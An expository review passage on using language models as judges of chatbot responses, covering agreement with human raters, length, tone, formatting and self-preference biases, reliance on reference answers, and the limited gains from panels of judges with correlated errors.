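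Few studies make this adjustment, though some warn that it is needed. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that its judges agreed with the human majority more than individual annotators agreed with each other, but cautioned that the comparison was uneven because a majority vote is less noisy than a single annotator's.

### Three years of better models

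Norman and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparison in spring 2026 with 21 judges from nine providers. They also used JudgeBench, with its correctness labels, and RewardBench, a set of pairs with one response marked as the better one. The whole evaluation produced about 541,000 judgments. These are six of the judges, with their ranks among the 21 in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa |
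|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 (7th) | 0.61 (9th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 0.40 (19th) | 0.33 (17th) |

The best raw agreement on MT-Bench was 85%, the same as GPT-4's in 2023. Norman and colleagues excluded only the pairs that people had called ties, whereas the 2023 figure also excluded GPT-4's own ties and reversals, which made it easier to reach. Even so, judges have improved far less on MT-Bench than on other benchmarks. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench, but went from 0.45 to 0.45 to 0.46 on MT-Bench.

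The most likely explanation is that human disagreement limits how high a judge can score on MT-Bench. No judge can agree with both of two people who voted for different answers, whereas a better judge can find more of the errors that decide a JudgeBench pair. An MT-Bench score in the mid-80s is therefore little help in telling which of two modern judges is better.

For every judge, kappa on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement. Chance explains only 7 to 15 points of that gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance and write that 85% agreement on MT-Bench means a kappa of about 0.48. With 85% agreement, kappa would be 0.78 if there were three equally common options and 0.70 if there were two. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa appears to include. A kappa of 0.48 with three balanced options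 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties counted. Raw agreement exaggerates how well judges predict human votes, but on MT-Bench the treatment of ties seems to matter more than the correction for chance.

Judges' rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. Norman and colleagues' abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but their full results show Llama 3.3 70B falling 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Some of this movement is noise. All 21 judges scored within 0.14 of each other on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference could move a judge several places. But close scores don't explain why Llama's kappa fell from 0.47 to 0.28. It predicted people's preferences about as well as GPT-5.4 did but was much worse at identifying correct answers. The researchers' limits on built-in reasoning may also have held some judges back,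 especially on JudgeBench.

### Newer judges and closer comparisons

Studies from late 2026 used harder material than MT-Bench and report lower agreement. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes through a website where people submit a dataset and a question, receive complete reports from two anonymous models, and vote for the one they prefer. On 500 of these pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge matched the user's vote 67.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna 66.2%. There was no tie option, so these figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.33 if the two positions won equally often.

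It is hard to tell how good that is because only one person voted on each pair. If a second user would have agreed with the first 67% of the time, the judges did as well as people, but if the figure is 85%, they did badly. Some pairs were also not close, since the 12 competing models ranged widely in strength.

Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 chatbots once from the users' votes and once from each judge's verdicts on the same 500 pairs. The correlation between the users' ranking and the judge's was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna, where 1 would mean the same order. A judge that is wrong on a third of pairs could still rank chatbots correctly if its errors cancelled out, but here they did not fully cancel. Some of the mismatch is sampling error, because each chatbot appeared in only about 83 of the comparisons.

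*Distill, Debate, Discover*, the study of research ideas, provides the human baseline that DSArena lacks. With ties allowed, two human annotators gave exactly the same verdict on only 44% of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol matched a human annotator on 63.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 65.0%. Much of the judges' lead disappears when ties are set aside. GPT-5.6 Sol and the annotator picked opposite winners on 10.0% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 and the annotator on 7.3%, compared with 10.0% for two annotators. The judges and annotators differed mainly over when to call a tie. With only 150 comparisons, the true agreement between annotators could be anywhere from 30% to 58%.

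Human preferences seem even harder to match when the responses contain advertisements. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collects human preferences between such chatbot responses, and a majority vote of eight judges matched the human choice of A, B or a tie only 48% to 50% of the time. A small model trained on preferences of this kind reached 51% to 56%. Even that model was wrong nearly half the time, so the preferences themselves may be hard to predict.

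Stronger models did not always help on the software ratings either. He and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 the same tasks as the older judges. The newer models scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on whether a note explained the reason for a code change, below GPT-4's 0.75. They used the prompts that had worked best for the older judges, so better prompts might narrow the gap. None of these studies used pairs of ordinary chatbot answers of nearly equal quality, with several human votes on each pair. A developer choosing between two good chatbots would most want to see that comparison.

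### Tests that do not depend on preference

Researchers can avoid the human ceiling by creating pairs with a known answer. In *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document and planted a single flaw in one of them. For example, the chatbot might contradict itself or invent an answer that the document doesn't give. A judge received credit only if it chose the better conversation, found the turn with the flaw and named the type of flaw, so it couldn't earn credit just by guessing the better conversation or by choosing it because of the wrong fault.

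The researchers tested 21 judges on 652 pairs and gave both the judges and the pairs ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The probability that a judge gets a pair right is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) ÷ 400))

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1959, and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest, 762. By median rating, the hardest type of flaw was failing to ask what an ambiguous question meant (1525). On a pair with that rating, the formula gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 92% chance of full credit, Claude Opus 4.7 (rated 1510) 48%, and GPT-OSS-120B (rated 867) 2%.

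GPT-OSS-120B ranked third on RewardBench and sixth on JudgeBench in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but 20th of 21 here. The ranks aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges and reasoning settings. Still, the contrast suggests that skill at choosing between two short answers may not carry over to long conversations.

Tests with known answers have their own problems. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest, so they also removed the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs. Changing the model that wrote the conversations from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 moved Opus from 11th to 3rd among the judges and GPT-5.5 from 2nd to 7th, while the other judges kept almost the same order. Labels based on planted flaws can also differ from human preferences, since users may not notice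 the contradiction that decides the label.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) asked 54 model judges and three human experts to score 1,994 answers to factual questions as 0, 0.5 or 1. Each answer came with a reference answer, which left little room for taste. The experts agreed closely with one another, with an average kappa of 0.80.

Han and colleagues first required a judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. A judge can pass this test while scoring every answer 0.3 too low, because correlation ignores a constant error. It puts the answers in the right order but gives most of them the wrong score. In one of their examples, such a judge has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. They therefore also compared each judge's average kappa with the average kappa between the experts. Of the 36 judges that passed the correlation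 test, they classed 23 as "human-like", meaning within one standard deviation of the human average, and four as "super-consistent", meaning above that range.

These labels rest on small differences. The highest-ranked judge, Mixtral 8x22B, had a kappa of 0.813, against 0.801 for the experts. Three experts also provide only three pairs from which to estimate normal human variation. Mixtral 8x22B ranked last of the 21 judges on JudgeBench, so a model can evidently be good at checking an answer against a reference but poor at deciding which of two answers is correct without one.

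### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

None of these agreement figures says how much is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 examples. For a comparison of two chatbots, it works like this:

1. The raters and the judge give verdicts on the same pairs.
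2. The researcher sets one rater aside. On each pair, the researcher checks how many of the remaining raters the judge agrees with, and how many of them the absent rater agrees with.
3. The researcher counts the pairs on which the judge did at least as well as the absent rater, and the pairs on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. If they did equally well, the pair counts for both.
4. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper and faster than a person. It beats the absent rater if its share of pairs is higher than the rater's share minus the allowance, and a significance test shows that this is unlikely to be luck.
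5. The researcher repeats this with each rater set aside in turn. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three raters choose X, Y and Y on one pair of responses, and the judge chooses Y. If we set aside the first rater, the judge agrees with both remaining raters and the first rater agrees with neither, so the pair counts for the judge. If we set aside the second rater, the remaining choices are X and Y. The judge and the second rater each match one of them, so the pair counts for both.

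Suppose that over 100 pairs the judge does at least as well as the first rater on 92, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 90. Subtracting an allowance of 10 percentage points from the rater's 90% leaves 80% for the judge to beat. The judge's share, 92%, is higher by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain, so the judge beats this rater. Calderon and colleagues call the average of the judge's shares across all the raters the average advantage probability, and researchers can use it to compare judges.

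This design avoids the unfair comparison in the MT-Bench figures because it compares the judge and the absent rater with the same remaining people. The allowance means a judge can pass while being slightly worse than a person, which is reasonable if the aim is to save money but should be stated. Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one combination passed. That is a modest result, since many combinations had a chance to pass on each dataset. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also now old. A pass applies only to the task and the kind of rater tested, so someone comparing chatbots for nurses would need votes from nurses.

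### When raters have good reasons to differ

All these measures score a judge higher when it agrees with the majority. That makes sense if the people in the minority made mistakes, but not if they had different preferences.

If 60% of users consistently prefer a short answer and 40% consistently prefer a detailed one, two random users agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A judge that always chooses the short answer agrees with a random user 60% of the time, so it appears to outperform people even though it never agrees with the other 40%. If one chatbot always writes short answers and another always writes detailed ones, this judge will report a 100% win rate for the first, where a survey of users would find 60%. A judge that chose the short answer at random 60% of the time would get the win rate right, but it would agree with a random user only 52% of the time.

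Verdicts can therefore match human preferences on a large share of individual pairs and still give a misleading picture of how popular each chatbot is. This matters in practice when groups of users have different preferences, as Petrova and colleagues found with younger and older people, because one set of verdicts cannot match both groups.

Low agreement can be just as ambiguous. In 37 of the DSArena comparisons, all three judges considered one report more correct and the other better illustrated. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users chose it in 41%. In one case, a user preferred the report with stronger charts, but two of the judges said they preferred the other because it did not treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference. A company that wants to know which report its customers will like should count that as an error by the judges,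 though a hospital that plans to act on the report might prefer the judges' choice. The figures cannot establish that the users were wrong, because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct.

Some mismatches come from the judge's instructions. In the drug discovery study, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was consistently one step stricter than the annotators on completeness and one step more generous on structural clarity. The judge applied the written criteria, while the annotators considered whether the answer would be useful in practice. Rewriting the criteria might bring their scores closer without changing the model.

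Researchers can reveal such cases by keeping the individual votes instead of publishing only the majority. He and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items on which people largely agree and items on which they don't, with a held-out person's agreement on each set for comparison. A judge that contradicts a unanimous vote has probably made a mistake or applied a different standard. When the vote is split, either verdict may be defensible, and the split is worth reporting. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test that accounts for minority opinions in subjective tasks.

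## What sways a verdict besides quality

A judge may disagree with people because of the order in which it sees the responses, an effect the swap test measures. Features of the responses themselves, such as length or formatting, may also sway it. Their effects are harder to isolate because a longer or better-formatted answer may really be better.

### Length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of length with a "repetitive list" test. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. A five-point list, for example, became a ten-point list that made each point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each chose the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 chose it in 2 (8.7%).

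In 2026, Norman and colleagues reported verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. This number is the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict across ordinary MT-Bench pairs. It is not a failure rate, so it doesn't establish that judges have improved dramatically. The answers in each pair also differ in content, so the correlation mixes a judge's response to length with its response to everything else. Even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation if the longer answers were better, and a bias toward length could produce no correlation if they were worse.

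Five of the same models also took a test much closer to the 2023 one. *Judging the Judges* used 50 pairs in which a Gemini model had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter. A similar test compared identical content with and without formatting:

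| Judge | Length correlation, ordinary pairs | Preference for expanded answers | Preference for formatted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The correlations are all close to zero, yet three of the five judges clearly favoured the expanded answers. A low correlation on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't show that a judge is unaffected by padding.

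In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini penalised obvious filler but always preferred an answer with empty, authoritative-sounding elaboration to the same answer without it. They then gave 15 judges sets of 30 answers built from true and false statements, and added elaboration regardless of accuracy. Each set had five fully correct answers. Rankings based on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts put only 56% of these in the top five, while rankings based on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 put all of them there. The stronger models judged only one to three sets each, so this is weak evidence that they are immune to such padding.

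Judges can still choose longer responses far more often than shorter ones. When Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of uncontrolled length, the longer one won 74% of the pairs with a winner. That fell to 57% after they made the summarising models rewrite each summary until it passed a word-count check. They had no human votes on these summaries, so the longer ones may have deserved some of their original wins.

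More comparisons of the same kind would not settle how much. Xu and colleagues show why with a standard model of pairwise comparison. Leaving out position, the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 depends on:

(*q*₁ − *q*₂) + *c*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Here *q* is a response's quality, *x* is 1 if the response is elaborated and 0 if it is terse, and *c* is the judge's bias towards elaboration. Suppose an elaborated response has a quality of 2 and *c* is 1. Its apparent quality is 3, the same as if its quality were 3 and the judge had no bias. If we add 1 to the quality of every elaborated response and set *c* to 0, the predicted verdicts stay the same for every pair. Xu and colleagues collected up to 26 times as many comparisons and gained no information about *c*.

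Having the judge compare a terse and an elaborated version of the same content helps isolate its length bias. Since the two versions are equal in quality, any preference comes from that bias or from the order in which they appear, and swapping the order reveals the position effect. The repetitive list test already took this form.

Without such pairs, a statistical correction for length has to assume that length and quality are unrelated. If they are related, the correction also removes real differences in quality. People gave longer SummEval summaries higher scores, and when Xu and colleagues applied the correction to that dataset, the share of the best summaries they recovered fell from 52% to 43%.

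### Confident tone and formatting

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) isolated the effect of tone by rewriting one of two candidate responses to sound more certain while keeping its content. Verdicts shifted towards the rewritten response by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt, by at most 2 with the best prompt tested, and by 8 to 14 with the worst.

The effect of hedging can be stronger when a judge rates one person at a time. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate job interviews with identical technical content, 11 phrased with hedges and 11 with confidence. The model credited 7 of the confident candidates with at least a basic understanding of the subject, but only 2 of the hesitant ones. The sample is small, and the model is no longer among the strongest.

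*Judging the Judges* compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple way of marking up headings, bold text and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, as the table above shows. Some of that preference could reflect better readability, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53%. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced Claude Sonnet 4's score from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60.

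The 2023 study has no comparable test of tone or formatting, so it is unclear whether either effect has shrunk. Companies still treat both as problems. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October guidance describes a "halo effect", in which polished writing raises scores for unrelated qualities. Google recommends giving each criterion to a separate evaluator.

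### Self-preference

A judge model may usually choose its own answers because they are better. If people prefer GPT-4's answers on 70% of prompts, an unbiased GPT-4 should choose them on about 70% too. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that judges gave themselves with the win rates that people gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers called the result inconclusive.

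A judge's scores can also exceed human scores because the judge is lenient with everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, set out to separate quality, leniency and bias. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people scored each answer as well. A regression then estimated the terms of this equation for each judge:

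judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *s* + *f*

The term *a* is the judge's general leniency, and *b* is how closely the judge follows human scores. The self-bias, *s*, applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bias, *f*, applies only to answers from related models. The full version also adjusts for which quality the judge is scoring.

Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer and 0.65 to its own. If people instead rate the judge's own answer 0.9, the judge gives it 0.97. The gap is now 0.57, of which 0.32 comes from better quality and 0.25 is still self-bias.

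Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. These effects were small, with self-bias of around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias of that size could change the order of two models with close scores.

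The estimates of self-bias depend on the human scores. If the raters overlook a real strength in GPT-4o's answers and GPT-4o notices it, the regression counts the difference as self-bias. The same happens if a judge likes and writes in a style that people don't like. Length was not a problem here. Judges gave longer answers higher scores, but people did too, and the link effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores.

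In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on direct comparisons. They paired answers that GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. For each of 20 judges, they measured self-preference as how often it chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a score of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%, a score of −0.23. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were about neutral, and more capable models were not reliably fairer.

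Yang and colleagues say that the baseline also removes general preferences for length or style, but it can't remove them fully. Each pair of other models' answers enters the calculation twice, once with each answer designated. The baseline is therefore about half the share of pairs that the judge decided consistently, whatever style it prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could mean that it prefers a style other than its own, without recognising which answer it wrote.

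An uncertain judge can also look self-preferring, because a judge that can't solve a problem may well vote for a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and compared how strongly it favoured its own wrong answer, and another model's wrong answer, over a correct one. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being better than the correct one. Other models' wrong answers got about 43%, so only 19 points were specific to its own. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5%, of which only 0.3 points were specific to its own.

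Across all experiments, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and tended to be greater in larger models. That fits with *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), which found that more capable models were better at recognising their own text and worse at rejecting their own wrong answers. That paper's simplest recommendation is not to use a model as a judge in any comparison that includes its own output. The family bias reported in *Play Favorites* is a reason to exclude closely related models as well.

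### What the judge knows

A judge can also choose badly because it doesn't know the right answer, or fails to use what it knows. In the 2023 mathematics test, GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 cases. Failures fell to 6 when it was asked to reason step by step, and to 3 when it was given a reference solution instead.

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. They told 13 judges to grade answers against the reference provided, so an answer that matched the false reference should have counted as correct. With references swapped at random on a set of science questions, the judges' accuracy changed as follows:

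| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers were supposed to pass, so about 50% is no better than guessing. The worst failures were rejections of answers that matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge had given. This suggests that the judges could follow the procedure but prioritized what they had learned in training. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step prompts did not solve the problem, though GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset.

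Ignoring an absurd reference answer would be sensible if the judge's task were to decide what is true, but it causes problems when the reference is newer than the judge's training. The judge could then fail a chatbot for correctly naming the current holder of an office, even though the reference gives the same name.

### Comparing two responses or scoring each alone

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that pairwise comparison itself makes superficial preferences worse. By analogy, a job interviewer who compares two engineers may be drawn to the more fluent speaker, whereas one who assesses each candidate alone has to ask whether that person can do the job.

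They tested five judges on two sets of pairs. One was the deliberately deceptive part of LLMBar, in which the worse response looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. The other was MT-Bench. These are the accuracy figures for three of the judges:

| Judge | LLMBar, scored alone | LLMBar, compared | MT-Bench, scored alone | MT-Bench, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
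| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

All five judges did better on the deceptive pairs when they scored each response separately, but on MT-Bench four of the five did better when they compared the two responses.

In a more direct test of the argument, Jeong and colleagues had judges write an analysis of each response without seeing the other, then compare the two with both analyses in view. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the deceptive pairs rose from 68% to 78%. When it wrote the same kind of analysis with both responses visible, its accuracy was only 69%, so the gain came from examining each response separately.

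The case for abandoning comparison is weaker. Ordinary pairs of chatbot responses are not designed to mislead a judge, and GPT-4o, the strongest judge tested, scored only two points lower when comparing responses than when scoring them separately. On LLMBar, fine-grained scores based on token probabilities distinguished almost every pair, but on MT-Bench the judges gave plain ratings, which produce more ties and may have made separate scoring look worse than it is. None of the judges was a 2026 frontier model.

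### What these influences do to explanations

A judge that prefers a longer answer can praise it as thorough without mentioning length, and that praise may be accurate. *Judging the Judges* also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. For those pairs, "more thorough" would be a sound reason to choose the longer answer. For the expanded pairs it would be false, because the extra text contained no new facts. The judge could use the same wording in both cases, so a reader has to count the separate points in each response to check whether the longer one is more thorough.

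A confident tone can lead a model to give more credit for knowledge. In the hiring experiment, the Llama model credited five of the confident candidates with things like a "deep understanding" of technical skills. It credited none of the hesitant candidates with even a clear understanding, although their answers had the same content. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, explanations shifted in favour of the more assertive response even when the verdict stayed the same, so checking only the verdicts would have missed the effect of tone on those pairs.

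The effects of formatting and self-preference are harder to spot. A judge may call a bulleted answer "clearly organised", which is often true, but a reader can't tell from one explanation whether the judge gave organisation too much weight. A judge that favours its own style can likewise call that style clear or natural without mentioning who wrote the answer.

If a judge is told to follow a reference answer that is false, it may reject a response that matches the reference and explain that the response is factually wrong. This verdict breaks the instructions, but the explanation may be both true and faithful to the judge's actual reasons.

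A judge can criticize a response accurately and still reach the wrong verdict. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on the deceptive pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse response before choosing it, so a developer who discarded those explanations along with the verdicts would lose accurate criticism.

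## What additional judges contribute

A single judge may favour padding, bold headings or its own style of writing. If a model from another company has different weaknesses, the two should rarely be wrong about the same pair of responses. A panel that combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote, should then be right more often than its members are on their own.

Suppose three judges each choose the better response 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right 89.6% of the time, because all three judges are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With nine such judges, the majority would be right 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet argued in 1785 that if jurors do better than chance and vote independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of jurors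 grows.

Researchers usually trace the use of several judges to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), though that paper cites a method with several judges from the year before. The team, at the AI company Cohere, compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4. On three sets of factual questions, the judges decided whether each answer contained the reference answer. The panel agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4 did on all three sets (kappa of 0.76 against 0.63, 0.91 against 0.84, and 0.87 against 0.83), and it cost about an eighth to a seventh as much.

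Much of that lead did not come from voting. Claude 3 Haiku alone scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87, so the small models were good at this task. GPT-4's prompt also lowered its scores, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its lowest score from 0.63 to 0.73. Voting may have helped more when Verga and colleagues used direct comparisons to rank chatbots. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with Chatbot Arena's (Kendall's tau), compared with 0.73 for its best member and 0.67 for GPT-4.

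### Shared errors and effective votes

The 89.6% figure depends on the judges erring independently. Suppose that 10% of pairs mislead every judge, perhaps because the worse response is longer and sounds authoritative. On the remaining pairs, each judge errs independently one time in nine, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right on 86.9% of pairs. Nine judges would reach 89.9%, and no number of judges could pass 90%.

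A formula from survey statistics expresses this redundancy as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges. To find *r*, the researcher marks each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then averages the correlations between all pairs of judges. Averaging *n* independent votes divides their variance by *n*. When errors correlate, the variance falls less, and the formula gives the number of independent votes that would reduce it by the same amount. That number is *n* when *r* is 0 and 1 when *r* is 1. For any *r* in between, it cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, however many judges vote.

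In the example with the misleading pairs, *r* is 0.44, so three judges count as 1.6 independent votes and nine as 2.0. These numbers measure redundancy and do not translate directly into accuracy. Together, the nine judges were still right ten percentage points more often than any one of them.

### Nine judges, then thirty-two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tasks came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people answered each item. The most common human answer counts as correct. In two of these tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it chooses the likelier explanation of what happened between two events. The fourth task was choosing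 the better response in RewardBench. Each task had 1,000 items.

Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates but voted independently:

| Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
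| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if they had voted independently.

Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test, because finding that member takes labelled data. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average. An experimenter with a few hundred human votes on similar pairs can look for the best judge instead.

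Choosing judges from different companies helped less than supporters of panels assume. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between the two OpenAI models. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven companies was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes, possibly because the strongest models fail on the same hard items. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered their accuracy as a panel to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

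Some of the correlation comes from the items, because an ambiguous question will divide any group of voters. Kohli estimated that ten people would count as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three ChaosNLI tasks, so the fair standard for nine judges is well below nine. But ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

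Using more and newer judges did not change the result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave the same three ChaosNLI tasks to 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. By the same formula, the panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Those figures imply average error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than among Kohli's nine judges. The larger panel included as many as five models from one company, which may partly explain the higher correlations.

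A researcher may want a panel to reproduce how people split over two responses, such as 60 to 40, as well as pick the winner. Li and colleagues found that their 32 judges matched the full human split as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A third measure, of how varied the judges' departures from the human split were, gave 4.2 to 6.5 people. This measure is a poor guide to accuracy, because judges can depart from the human split in many different ways without their average coming any closer to it.

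Replacing judges improved panels more than adding them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped out at most two. On all three tasks, and on a fourth that involved spotting toxic comments, they found panels that were 25% to 56% more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th individually, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. They chose these panels from thousands of candidates and scored them on the same items used to choose them, so the small gains in accuracy might disappear on new items.

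### Repeating another model's mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same problem in material closer to chatbot judging than ChaosNLI. In one of its datasets, HealthBench, physicians had decided whether chatbot replies to medical questions met certain criteria. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, got 92 of these decisions wrong. When GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged those 92 cases, 55.8% of their verdicts repeated Jev's mistake.

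If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would have been 27.5%. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated this from how often each judge made the same kind of mistake on other replies with the same criterion and the same correct answer, so it already accounts for a judge that is generally too lenient or too strict on a criterion.

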